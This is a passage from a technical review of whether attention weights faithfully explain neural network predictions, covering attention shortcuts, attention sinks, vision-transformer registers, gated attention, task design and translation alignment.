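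### Breaking the link between weights and labels

Random attention pretraining, one of two remedies proposed by Bai and colleagues, works like a randomised trial. It first trains the later layers with random attention weights, so that "A" is highlighted equally often in both classes and can't become a sign of either. It then freezes those layers and trains only the attention layer, whose weights must work with a classifier that never learned to infer the class from which token is highlighted.

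Instance weighting keeps the learned weights but changes how much each training example counts. It multiplies the loss for an example with label y and attention weights m by

w = P(y) / P(y | m)

Suppose the classes are equally common, and 90 of the 100 reviews with a certain pattern of attention weights are positive. Each of the 90 then counts 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times, and each of the 10 negative reviews counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times. Both groups add up to 50, so the pattern alone no longer predicts the label. A separate classifier has to estimate P(y | m), the probability of the label given the pattern, and it has to be updated constantly because the attention weights change throughout training.

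The table shows the percentage of attention weight on the four default tokens. The recurrent version replaces sum pooling with a network that also uses the order of the tokens.

| Later layers and class | Ordinary training | Random pretraining | Instance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum pooling, positive | 68.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Sum pooling, negative | 93.5 | 20.6 | 6.7 |
| Recurrent, positive | 17.0 | 2.6 | 20.5 |
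| Recurrent, negative | 85.2 | 15.7 | 20.8 |

A shortcut depends on the difference between the classes, whereas Bai and colleagues emphasise the lower totals. Instance weighting did better on that difference than on the totals. In the recurrent model it slightly raised the share on positive reviews but almost removed the gap between the classes. Random pretraining left a visible gap. With sum pooling, "C" still got 20.2 percent of the weight on negative reviews and 2.3 percent on positive ones.

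They also tested whether the remedies improve explanations from L2X, a hard attention method that explains another model by selecting a few words or pixels from its input. The score is the percentage of inputs for which the explained model gives its original answer from the selected parts alone. This is a fair test for shortcuts because the explained model took no part in training the selector and can't use a code. In all but the first column of results, the selector also received the answer to be explained, which makes a code easy to form.

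| Data and parts selected | L2X | With the answer | With random pretraining | With instance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, 10 words | 89.2 | 48.8 | 97.1 | 94.3 |
| Yelp, 5 words | 88.2 | 77.8 | 99.0 | 87.7 |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s (MNIST), 25 pixels | 91.4 | 94.9 | 66.3 | 99.8 |
| Pullovers and shirts, 64 pixels | 77.3 | 85.3 | 89.4 | 95.4 |

On IMDb, access to the answer lowered the score to about the level of guessing, and the selector picked frequent words such as "and" along with rare ones. Both remedies fixed this. But random pretraining failed on the handwritten digits, scoring 66.3 percent compared with 94.9 percent without it. Although a few random words often reveal a review's sentiment, 25 random pixels rarely reveal a digit, so the later layers had little to learn from them. Random weights give an unbiased estimate in theory, but there are far too many combinations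 to learn from when most are useless.

Instance weighting assumes that the input affects the pattern of weights only through the label, which may be false. It also needs every pattern to occur with both labels. If "A" gets a high weight only in positive reviews, there are no negative reviews with that pattern to count more heavily. On Yelp, instance weighting did slightly worse than plain L2X.

Even a high score in this table doesn't establish faithfulness. A selector that has access to the answer can choose words that support it, whether or not the model being explained relied on those words when it classified the full review.

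### Weight on a vector that adds almost nothing

A token's contribution to the attention output is its weight multiplied by its value vector. Suppose a separator has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.05, while "brilliant" has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2. The separator's contribution has length 0.045 and that of "brilliant" has length 0.2, more than four times as much. An attention map would show only the weights, where the separator's is nine times as large.

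BERT gives much of its attention to uninformative tokens. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran the model on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, most of them 128 tokens long. Each passage had two paragraphs, with a separator token after each. If attention had been spread equally across all tokens, the two separators together would have received about 1.6 percent of it. In layers 6 to 10, they received more than half. Other heads attended heavily to the classification token in early layers, and to full stops and commas in late ones.

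Clark and colleagues proposed that the separator acts as a "no-op", a token where a head puts weight when its function doesn't apply. In one head, for example, the objects of verbs attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. The researchers doubted that separators collect information about the whole passage for other heads to use, because more than 90 percent of the attention from separators goes to separators, so little information from the passage could enter them.

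Their gradients support this. From layer 5 onwards, where separators receive high weight, the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight becomes very small. This gradient is the dot product of the token's value vector with the direction in which the loss is sensitive, so a tiny gradient means that the vector is short or points in a direction that hardly affects the loss.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the vectors directly. They wrote the output of a head at position i as

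yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (xWᵛ + bᵛ)Wᵒ

Here f(x) is the vector that the head multiplies by the attention weight α and sums across tokens, after applying the value matrix Wᵛ, its constant term bᵛ and the output matrix Wᵒ. A token's contribution was measured as the length of αf(x). On nearly the same Wikipedia data, the separators, the classification token, full stops and commas had large weights but generally small contributions. The rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. In translation models, the end-of-sentence token can attract weight in a similar way.

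More frequent words generally had shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length but only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT therefore discounts common words mainly through their vectors, which an attention map doesn't show. Correcting for vector length matters less for ordinary words, since vector length typically varied by only about 22 percent around the average.

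Norm analysis can identify a sink, but vector length is still an incomplete measure of influence because it ignores direction. A long vector may be as irrelevant to the answer as a short one. In the earlier photograph with the reversed scores, the sky adds nothing to the answer, yet its weight is about seven times the dog's, and multiplying by vector length raises that ratio to about eleven.

### Why sinks form

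Large language models put attention weight on their first token much as BERT puts it on separators. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which named this phenomenon the "attention sink", examined texts of 4,096 tokens. In all but the two lowest layers, more than half of the last token's attention often went to the first token.

The first token's high attention weight has little to do with its meaning. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token exceeded 0.3. In Llama 3 8B, 99 percent of heads met this criterion on natural text and 91 percent on random tokens. The first token's keys matched the queries of other tokens unusually well, and its value vectors were much shorter than average.

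The softmax function gives a simple reason for this arrangement. A head whose weights must sum to one can still add almost nothing to the output if it puts them on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Gu and colleagues tested this idea by training small language models with an extra key in each head and fixing its value vector at zero. The weights on the real tokens then become

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / [exp(e*) + exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₘ)]

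where e* is the score of the extra key. The share of heads with a sink on the first token dropped from 18 percent to zero, while 73 percent of heads had one on the extra key. The models predicted text as well as before. When the researchers gave the extra key a sufficiently long value vector instead, the sinks moved back to the first token. This is strong evidence that the models were placing spare weight where it would change the output least.

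Removing the requirement that weights sum to one had a similar effect. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Sinks then appeared in only 0.4 percent of heads, but rescaling the sigmoid weights to sum to one raised this to 30 percent. In models with a billion parameters, the unscaled sigmoid reduced the share of heads with sinks from 45 to 2.5 percent and slightly increased prediction loss, from 3.07 to 3.10.

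*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a single-layer softmax model needs an attention sink for at least one kind of task. In this task, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Any such model whose error approaches zero must put nearly all of its attention weight on the start token at every non-trigger position.

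The proof is by contradiction. If the model put substantial weight on ordinary tokens while its output was zero, its value matrix would have to shrink those tokens' vectors to almost nothing, and the model could not then recover their average at the trigger. For a model with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer, at one position. Attention that replaces softmax with ReLU, which can return zero for every token, solves the same task without any sink.

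The task is artificial, but some heads in real models behave similarly. Ran-Milo cites one in the language model Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) had already described that head. They treat sinks as a useful way for a model to control how much information it mixes between positions.

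Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how large language models make a token easy to recognise as a sink. An early layer writes extreme values into a few entries of that token's vector. Later layers rescale every vector to a standard length before computing attention, so these few entries dominate and the token's rescaled vector is nearly the same for every text. A head can then learn queries that reliably match it. Sun and colleagues still found sinks when they removed the extreme values by changing the normalisation. They also report that sinks can be suppressed without making the model worse at predicting text. This doesn't contradict Ran-Milo's theorem, which covers one task and doesn't extend to every architecture.

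### Background patches that store information

Some tokens that look uninformative do affect the output. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found bright spots in the attention maps of several image transformers, often on plain background. In the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, these spots made up about 2 percent of patches, and their output vectors were roughly ten times longer than normal. They appeared only in the larger models and after about a third of training.

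Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors of single patches to find out what the vectors contained. The classifiers identified a patch's position 41.7 percent of the time from a normal patch, but only 22.8 percent of the time from an unusual one. Unusual patches were better for identifying what the whole photograph showed. Classifiers identified aircraft models with 79.1 percent accuracy from one unusual patch, compared with 17.1 percent from one normal patch. The network had apparently replaced the local content of redundant patches with information about the whole image.

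A high weight on a patch of sky may therefore accurately reflect the network's computation, because the vector there can contain information about the aircraft. The weight misleads anyone who assumes the vector still describes the sky. The same may be true of some sinks in language models. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis that found the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. It also notes that sinks form on weakly informative image patches in vision-language models.

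Darcet and colleagues' remedy was to add register tokens, which are learned vectors that belong to no part of the image. The network can store information in them and discards them at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, and the researchers used four in most experiments. They then tested how well an existing method, LOST, could locate objects without labels on the VOC 2007 photographs:

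| Model | Without registers | With registers |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 11.7 | 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8 | 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 35.3 | 55.4 |

DINOv2 also improved slightly at classification, from 84.3 to 84.8 percent. The unusual vectors disappeared from all three models, but OpenCLIP got slightly worse at locating objects, so a cleaner map isn't always more useful. These tests don't measure faithfulness. A heat map drawn over the photograph leaves out the registers, which can hold information that affects the answer.

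Adding registers this way requires retraining the network. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) instead edits the activity of the neurons that create the unusual vectors in an already trained network. This is more practical for examining an existing model, although the edited network differs slightly from the one that made the original predictions.

### Gates that let a head contribute nothing

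A language model that can switch a head off has less need for a sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied the output of each head, Y, by a gate computed from the current token's hidden state, X:

Y′ = Y ⊙ sigmoid(XW)

The matrix W is learned, and each gate value lies between 0 and 1. When the gate is near 0, the head adds almost nothing, regardless of which tokens it attends to. Qiu and colleagues trained models with 15 billion parameters and compared several versions. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

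| Gate | Weight on the first token (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for each entry of a head's output | 4.8 | 5.761 |
| One gate per head | 7.3 | 5.792 |
| Same gates for all heads | 30.1 | 5.801 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7 | 5.820 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 36.4 | 5.917 |
| Gate limited to values from 0.5 to 1 | 45.1 | 5.900 |

The most informative comparison is the last row, where the gate has the same form as the best one but can't close. With that gate, the sink remained almost as strong as in the ordinary model. The gate on the value vectors can close, but it depends on the token receiving the weight rather than the querying token, so it can't switch a head off for one query and leave it on for the next.

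*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of this research, lists harder interpretation among the problems that sinks cause, and gating clearly removes most of the attention weight on sink tokens. But a gated model's attention weights don't include the gate value, which readers need to judge how much a token contributes. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on "brilliant" and its gate is 0.02, the word's vector enters the output multiplied by 0.018. The attention map looks more plausible because the weight is now on a meaningful word instead of an empty token, but the head still contributes almost nothing. Qiu and colleagues measured where the weight went and how well the models performed, but they did not test whether the new weights better predict the effect of changing the input.

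### Telling the causes apart

Bai and colleagues began their paper with Clark and colleagues' finding that separators and punctuation receive large attention weights. The evidence on BERT fits a sink, which absorbs attention with little effect on the output, better than a shortcut, in which the weight itself encodes the answer. Changing a shortcut's weight should change the output, but the gradients for the separator's weight were tiny.

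Multiplying each weight by the length of the token's value vector is a quick first check. A sink's contribution shrinks, while a shortcut token's stays large, because "A" has an ordinary word vector. A difference in weights between the classes is weaker evidence of a shortcut. For example, a head that detects negation may attend to a sink more often in positive reviews because they contain fewer negations.

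Interventions inside the attention layer give a clearer answer. Each one changes only the uninformative tokens and leaves the weights and vectors of all other tokens as they were, without rescaling. The pure cases predict these results:

| Change to the uninformative tokens | Shortcut | Sink | Stored information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set their value vectors to zero | Output changes | Little change | Output changes |
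| Insert their weights from an input of another class | Output moves towards that class | Little change | Little change if the weights are similar |
| Insert their value vectors from an input of another class | Little change | Little change | Output moves towards that class |

In a shortcut, the information is in the attention weights, and the vector of "A" is the same in every review. The gentler kind of ablation that Kadem and Zheng describe for whole heads replaces a vector with its average over the dataset. Doing this to the vector of "A" would change nothing, so it would miss the shortcut.

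Deleting the token from the input is also a poor test, because softmax then redistributes its weight. In the example with the separator and "brilliant", if the two vectors point in the same direction, the attended input has a length of 0.245. Setting the separator's vector to zero lowers this to 0.2, but deleting the separator gives "brilliant" all of the weight and raises the length to 2. The separator would then look extremely important, although its vector contributed less than a fifth of the original length. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* gives the same explanation for why language models degrade severely when their first tokens are removed.

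Inserting attention weights from another input may violate the validity condition, because it can create combinations of weights and tokens that were absent from training. Inserting weights from a different input of the same class helps control for this, because those combinations are also unfamiliar. If the classifier reads the class from the weights themselves, same-class weights should leave the answer unchanged, while weights from the other class should reverse it. In a transformer, a researcher would have to swap the weights in many heads at once, because another head could also encode the class.

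## Task design: a second input and the need for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter's classifiers lost little performance on several datasets when all attention weights were equal, so those tasks hardly needed learned attention. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues asked in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) whether other tasks need it more. They concluded that attention weights explain a model's output when the input has two texts or the output is a translation, but not when the model classifies a single text.

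### What uniform and shuffled weights cost

Most of their models were recurrent, with one attention layer. In the single-text tasks, the model classified film reviews (SST and IMDb), Yelp reviews and the topics of AG News articles. In two of the paired-text tasks, SNLI and MultiNLI, it decided whether a premise entailed a hypothesis, contradicted it or did neither. In the others, it answered questions about CNN news articles and about the short artificial stories in the bAbI dataset.

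Vashishth and colleagues trained and tested some models with uniform attention weights. In models that had learned their own weights, they made the weights uniform or shuffled them only at test time. The table shows accuracy with learned weights (BLEU for translation), then the change in points.

| Task | Learned weights | Uniform, training and testing | Uniform, testing only | Shuffled, testing only |
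|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDb | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| CNN questions | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| bAbI, one supporting sentence | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

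Random weights lower performance about as much as uniform ones. Training with uniform weights tests whether the task needs learned attention, while imposing them on a finished model tests whether that model depends on its weights. The two tests may not agree. The IMDb task barely needs learned attention, but a model trained with it loses 6.3 points when its weights are made uniform.

### The gating argument

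In the single-text models, the score of word i depends only on its own hidden state hᵢ and on learned parameters that are the same for every text:

eᵢ = c · tanh(Whᵢ + b)

Vashishth and colleagues compare attention over a single text with a gating unit, which multiplies each part of the input by a number computed from the input itself. An attention layer does the same, but with a softmax where a gate usually uses a sigmoid. The comparison doesn't hold in paired-text tasks, where the weights also depend on the other text, or in translation, where they also depend on the decoder's state. They infer that single-text weights don't reflect the reasoning behind a prediction.

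This inference is too strong because the comparison concerns how a model computes its weights, while faithfulness is about what a reader can learn from them about the output. A gate that blocks every word except "brilliant" would be a very good guide to what the model used. Some single-text models, such as Serrano and Smith's models without an encoder, have also done well in tests of faithfulness.

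### A second text that arrives only through the weights

The large losses on SNLI and MultiNLI have a simpler explanation than a difference between gates and attention. In the paired-text models, the score of premise word i is

eᵢ = c · tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂q)

where q is the final state of the encoder that reads the hypothesis. The classifier then receives α₁h₁ + … + αₘhₘ, a weighted sum of premise states. The hypothesis appears in the weights and nowhere else. With uniform weights, the classifier receives the same vector for every hypothesis, so it has to judge the relation between two sentences after receiving only one.

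The accuracies fit this account. Subtracting the losses leaves 33.9 percent on SNLI and 34.5 percent on MultiNLI, close to the 33.3 percent expected from guessing among three labels. Retraining made almost no difference on SNLI because the model still didn't receive one of the sentences. In translation, retraining recovered about two thirds of the loss because the decoder still received an average of the source words.

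Vashishth and colleagues also tested a design in which the hypothesis encoder starts from the final state of the premise encoder. They don't specify the classifier's input for this version, but uniform attention weights reduced SNLI accuracy from 78.1 to 33.9 percent, which suggests that the hypothesis again reached the classifier only through attention.

These losses show that the models depend on their weights, but not that the weights are faithful. *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models* (Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli, 2018) uses the premise "A kid is playing in the garden". It contradicts the hypothesis that the kid is taking a nap in the garden and, according to the example, entails that the kid is having fun there. The premise states are the same in both cases, so the classifier can give different answers only if the weights differ. A model could put its weight on "playing"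 for a contradiction and on "garden" for an entailment, or the reverse, as long as the classifier learned which word went with which label. Either way, the weights would encode the label, as in the shortcuts of Bai and colleagues, and shuffling them would ruin the predictions.

Ghaeini and colleagues studied the ESIM model, whose later layers receive the states of both sentences directly. It correctly labelled three hypotheses for this premise as contradiction, neutral and entailment, yet its attention maps for the three looked much alike. The maps showed which words the model had matched, but not how the matches affected the decision. Gradients with respect to the attention scores did differ, and for the contradiction they were largest between "is playing" and "taking a nap" and for the matching phrase about the garden.

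Ghaeini and colleagues also compared a small and a large version of ESIM on the hypothesis "A man ordered a book". When the premise said that John or Mary ordered a book, the small model predicted "neutral" both times, while the large one predicted "entailment" for John and "contradiction" for Mary. The two models' attention maps were again similar. They presented only a few selected examples and did not check the gradients by changing words, but the examples are enough to show that a second text doesn't by itself make attention an explanation.

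A fairer test of the need for attention would give the classifier both texts by a route other than attention before making the weights uniform. Any remaining drop in performance would come from the missing word matches rather than a missing sentence.

### What the human judges measured

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three highest-weighted words were relevant to the model's prediction. For each of two tasks, the judges rated 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights.

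| Task and weights | Weights judged meaningful (%) | Prediction correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb, original | 84 | 91 |
| IMDb, shuffled | 12 | 84 |
| bAbI, original | 98.5 | 98 |
| bAbI, shuffled | 22 | 24 |

The judges agreed closely with one another, but they could judge only whether the words looked relevant, so their ratings measure plausibility. They rated the original weights highly on both tasks. The tasks differ in the last column, which doesn't depend on human judgment. Shuffling the weights hardly affected the predictions on IMDb, the single-text task, but ruined most of those on bAbI.

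In one IMDb example, "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video", the words "great", "too" and "bad" had the highest weights. The model had picked out words that express positive or negative sentiment.

### Single-text tasks in transformers

The contrast between tasks with one text and tasks with two did not carry over to BERT. Vashishth and colleagues fine-tuned it on both kinds of task, and performance fell substantially on both as they shuffled the attention weights in more of its layers. They explain that the gating argument doesn't extend to self-attention, where each weight depends on two tokens. Shuffling also disrupts the flow of information between words at every layer. The small effect on single texts therefore depends on using a recurrent classifier with one attention layer, as well as on the task.

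*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) replaced the attention of some heads in the pretrained language model Qwen3-4B with fixed average patterns that ignore the content of the input. On SST-2, a version of the film-review task, accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points when the heads were selected by the variance of their attention. With a different selection rule, replacing 20 percent of the heads lowered accuracy by about 25.6 points. On a single-text task, the model can thus do without input-dependent weights in many heads, but which heads are replaced matters. The experiment doesn't test whether the weights of the important heads identify the important words.

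### How a word's link to the label shapes its weight

Single-text tasks also differ in how closely individual words go with one label. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, analysed how this affects attention in a model without an encoder, where a word has the same vector, e, in every text. Two learned vectors, V and W, give each word two scores:

attention score: a = (e · V) / λ

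polarity score: s = e · W

A softmax over the attention scores gives the weights α₁, …, αₘ. The answer is "positive" if the weighted average of the polarity scores, S = α₁s₁ + … + αₘsₘ, is above zero. The scaling factor λ, which is √d in the formula of Vaswani and colleagues, controls how strongly the weights can differ.

As the attention score of word j rises, S changes at the rate αⱼ(sⱼ − S). In a positive review, "brilliant" has a higher polarity than the review as a whole, so giving it more weight raises S and lowers the loss. In a negative review, "dull" has a lower polarity than the review as a whole, so giving it more weight lowers S, which also lowers the loss. Training therefore raises the attention scores of both words.

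Sun and Lu treat the corresponding push on neutral words as close to zero. Their formula suggests that it is usually negative, because a word such as "film" pulls S towards zero in both kinds of review. A negative push strengthens their conclusion that words clearly linked to one label should end up with more attention than neutral ones.

A second effect works against this pattern. Training also moves the vectors of positive words along W and those of negative words in the opposite direction. Unless V and W are at right angles, this raises the attention scores for one class and lowers them for the other. This side effect is proportional to 1/λ and the useful effect to 1/λ², so the side effect dominates when λ is large.

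Sun and Lu observed both outcomes on SST. With λ = 10, positive and negative words generally had higher attention scores than neutral ones. With λ = 100, positive words scored below neutral ones, which is the first error mode of Pandey and colleagues in natural text. Accuracy hardly changed:

| λ | SST | IMDb | Baseball or hockey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 54.8 |
| 1 | 74.4 | 79.5 | 88.4 |
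| 10 | 82.2 | 89.2 | 92.8 |
| 100 | 81.2 | 89.3 | 92.8 |
| 10,000 | 79.6 | 89.3 | 92.8 |

When λ is large, the weights are nearly equal and the polarity scores determine the prediction. When λ is very small, a single word can take almost all the weight, and the model does little better than guessing. With an LSTM encoder, accuracy on SST was still 79.8 percent at λ = 0.001, probably because one hidden state can hold information from the whole review.

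Sun and Lu restored the expected order at a large λ by adding a penalty that keeps V · W small. The penalty did not noticeably improve accuracy, so ordinary training does little to favor that solution.

Their analysis sorts words into positive, negative and neutral ones, which leaves out words like "not" whose effect depends on their neighbours. It also applies more to attention scores than to attention weights, because each weight is relative to the other words' scores. In the three-word review "is this progress", all three words had negative attention scores, but "progress" still received the largest weight.

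### Adding a score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, built a score for each word into the model itself. Their method, task-scaling, multiplies each hidden state by its attention weight and by a number sᵢ that depends only on the word at that position:

x̃ = α₁s₁h₁ + … + αₘsₘhₘ

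In the simplest of three versions, the model learns one number per vocabulary word, multiplies the word's input vector by that number and sums the entries of the result to get sᵢ. Since sᵢ doesn't depend on the surrounding text, it should partly offset the mixing in the encoder.

They tested the method on film reviews, news topics, tweets about drug side effects, and hospital records of anemia, with five encoders including BERT. Unlike Serrano and Smith, they removed words from the input and reran the whole model. They recorded how often removing the top-ranked word changed the decision (higher is better) and what share of the words they had to remove before it changed (lower is better). The table gives averages for the simplest version.

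| Attention type and ranking | Top word changes decision (%), ordinary → scaled | Share removed, ordinary → scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, weight | 8.4 → 7.3 | 0.44 → 0.39 |
| Additive, gradient | 8.2 → 10.2 | 0.36 → 0.21 |
| Additive, weight × gradient | 11.7 → 14.0 | 0.32 → 0.17 |
| Dot-product, weight | 5.4 → 4.3 | 0.60 → 0.52 |
| Dot-product, gradient | 6.9 → 10.9 | 0.42 → 0.22 |
| Dot-product, weight × gradient | 8.2 → 11.8 | 0.41 → 0.21 |

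"Gradient" here means the gradient of the prediction with respect to the attention weight. Most of the gain appears only in the rankings that use this gradient. The plain weights became slightly worse at identifying the single most important word, as they did with the two other versions of the method. This is probably because a word's contribution now includes sᵢ, which the gradient reflects and the weight does not. The attention map of a scaled model therefore omits part of the calculation.

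Some of the improvement also comes from a change in the model rather than a better ranking. Task-scaling usually reduced the share of words that had to be removed to change the decision even for explanation methods that don't use attention, so the scaled models probably depend on fewer words. On the hospital records, which average 2,180 words, the number to remove fell from 220 to 44, which makes the decision easier to explain. Predictive performance stayed about the same in most cases, although one version lowered BERT's F1 on SST from 0.91 to 0.85.

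### Training attention on human evidence

If people have marked the words that justify each label, a model can learn to attend to them. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, did this for sentences that express an attitude or an effect of one thing on another. They added a second term to the usual loss:

loss = usual loss + 0.3 × KL(A ‖ α)

The target A spreads its weight equally over the marked words. The faithfulness test masks each word in turn to find the one whose masking lowers the model's confidence most. It then counts how many words a reader would have to check, in descending order of attention weight, to reach that word.

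On the GFBF dataset, where sentences say that one thing helps or harms another, a reader following the untrained attention had to check 8.5 words to find the most influential one when the prediction was correct. The words ranked above it held 0.78 of the weight, against the 0.5 expected from a random ranking, so the attention was systematically wrong. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", for example, the model attended to "Medicare". Training on the marked words cut the number of words to check to 2.0 and the misplaced weight to 0.10, and the model then attended to "hurt". With annotations for only 100 examples, the number of words to check fell to 2.1. With all the annotations, accuracy rose from 80.4 to 88.7 percent.

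On MPQA, a dataset of attitudes in news text, the same method produced weights that were plausible but not faithful. People preferred the trained attention maps in 34.7 percent of comparisons and the untrained ones in 18.0 percent, with the rest undecided. But a reader of the trained maps had to check 17 words to find the most influential one, and the words ranked above it held 0.69 of the weight, which is worse than random.

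Zhong and colleagues suspect that the length of the marked passages explains the difference. The passages average fewer than two words in GFBF and more than four in MPQA, where they include words the model may not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". They did not test this by shortening the passages, and the datasets differ in other ways.

Plausibility is the more common measure in this line of work. For example, *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) found that human judges preferred explanations from a text classifier trained on marked evidence to explanations from one with ordinary attention.

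Such training seems able to change a transformer's attention weights without changing much else. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) trained models to give more importance to marked words, then measured that importance with six methods. In its first set of results, a model trained through its attention weights scored 76.0 when measured by attention and between 37.4 and 69.4 on the other five measures. A model trained through gradients multiplied by inputs scored 56.5 on attention but was within three points of the first model on each of the other measures. The training objectives differed slightly, so the comparison isn't exact. Even so, using attention both to train a model and to evaluate it will exaggerate the improvement.

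Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained the last-layer attention of four small transformers on marked words. Average performance improved on 6 to 8 of 14 task versions, depending on the model. The clearest gain was a 14 percent rise in BERT's F1 when recognising arguments on topics absent from its training data, compared with 1 percent on familiar topics. Kamp and colleagues measured classification but not the faithfulness of the trained weights, so Zhong and colleagues' result on GFBF still lacks a direct counterpart in a pretrained transformer.

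### Task properties that help or harm

The best-supported task property for narrowing the gap between attended and decisive inputs is having a few words that settle the label by themselves, such as "hurt" in GFBF or the few reliable signs of diabetes in hospital records. Moving attention weight away from these words makes the model less accurate, and human annotators can mark them precisely. The gap is harder to narrow in long reviews that repeat the same sentiment, because a model can do nearly as well with equal weights.

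Tasks that require a model to look something up also favour selective attention. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares theories of what transformers can compute. It proves that a retrieval task which softmax attention solves efficiently needs programs of exponential size under a theory that treats attention as uniform averaging, and it reports the same gap in small trained transformers. But uniform averaging is enough for counting tasks, such as deciding whether most of the symbols in a sequence are ones.

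A task can involve two items without requiring selective attention. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) trained a transformer on transitive inference, which means working out the order of two items from known comparisons between others. The model's attention weights became almost exactly uniform, because concentrating on one item could only make the answer less certain. The equal weights accurately reflect that both items matter, but they don't show which item comes first.

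A second text therefore helps mainly when it indicates which words are relevant and those words contain the answer, as in the bAbI stories. It is harmful when it can influence the classifier only through the attention weights, because the weights then have to encode the second text as well as select from the first.

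## Machine translation

Translation looks like the best case for reading attention weights as an explanation. Each word of a translation usually comes from one or two words of the source sentence, and anyone who knows both languages can identify them. Uniform weights also reduce a translation model's performance far more than that of most single-text classifiers. *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) gives the example of a network translating "history is a great teacher" into German. When the network produced "ist", it put most of its weight on "is", although nobody had trained it to match words.

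### Word alignment as a yardstick

Word alignment matches each translated word to the source word or words it translates. Statistical translation systems, which dominated the field before neural networks, relied on it. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) explains that neural translators can work without it, but that alignments remain useful for transferring annotations from one language to another and for computer-assisted translation.

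To test attention, researchers usually take the source word with the highest weight for each translated word and compare these links with links drawn by hand. Annotators mark some links as sure and others as only possible. If A is the set of links that a method proposes, S the set of sure links, and P the set of all marked links, then

alignment error rate = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

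where the vertical bars count links. Suppose the annotators mark four sure links and two possible ones, and a method proposes five links, of which three are sure and one is possible. Its error rate is 1 − (3 + 4)/(5 + 4), or 22 percent.

Alignment error rate belongs to the label standard, because the correct links between words depend on the two sentences and are the same for every model. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, point out that a model translating a verb may also attend to the verb's subject and object, which can determine the verb's meaning. A faithful explanation should include those words, but doing so would raise its alignment error rate.

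Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, give an example in which a good word alignment has to omit a word that the model depends on. The German word "nur" ("only") had no counterpart in an English reference translation, but by their measure it made the model much less likely to write "should". They advise against using alignment to judge explanation methods like theirs, because the correct alignment is often ambiguous.

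### A shift by one word

Koehn and Knowles compared attention with the output of fast-align, an alignment program from the era of statistical translation. For each word that a recurrent translation model wrote, they checked whether the highest attention weight was on the source word that fast-align had chosen. Attention and fast-align agreed for 72 to 78 percent of words in five of the six translation directions tested, including English to German, but for only 14.9 percent from German to English.

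Koehn and Knowles show a German–English example in which every attention link is off by one position. The translations were good in both directions. Koehn and Knowles had seen equally large mismatches with other training data and knew of no intuitive explanation.

The encoder may have mixed information between neighbouring words. If the hidden state next to "Bericht" also contains the meaning of "Bericht", the decoder can write "report" while attending to the neighbour. Training doesn't penalize such a shift, because the loss depends only on the translation. A person who doesn't know German would also find the shift hard to notice, since the attention map still moves through the sentence in an orderly way.

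### Weights computed before the word is chosen

Using attention weights as alignments has another problem, which Ding and colleagues trace to the order of the computation. At each step, the decoder computes these weights, uses the attended input to assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and only then chooses a word.

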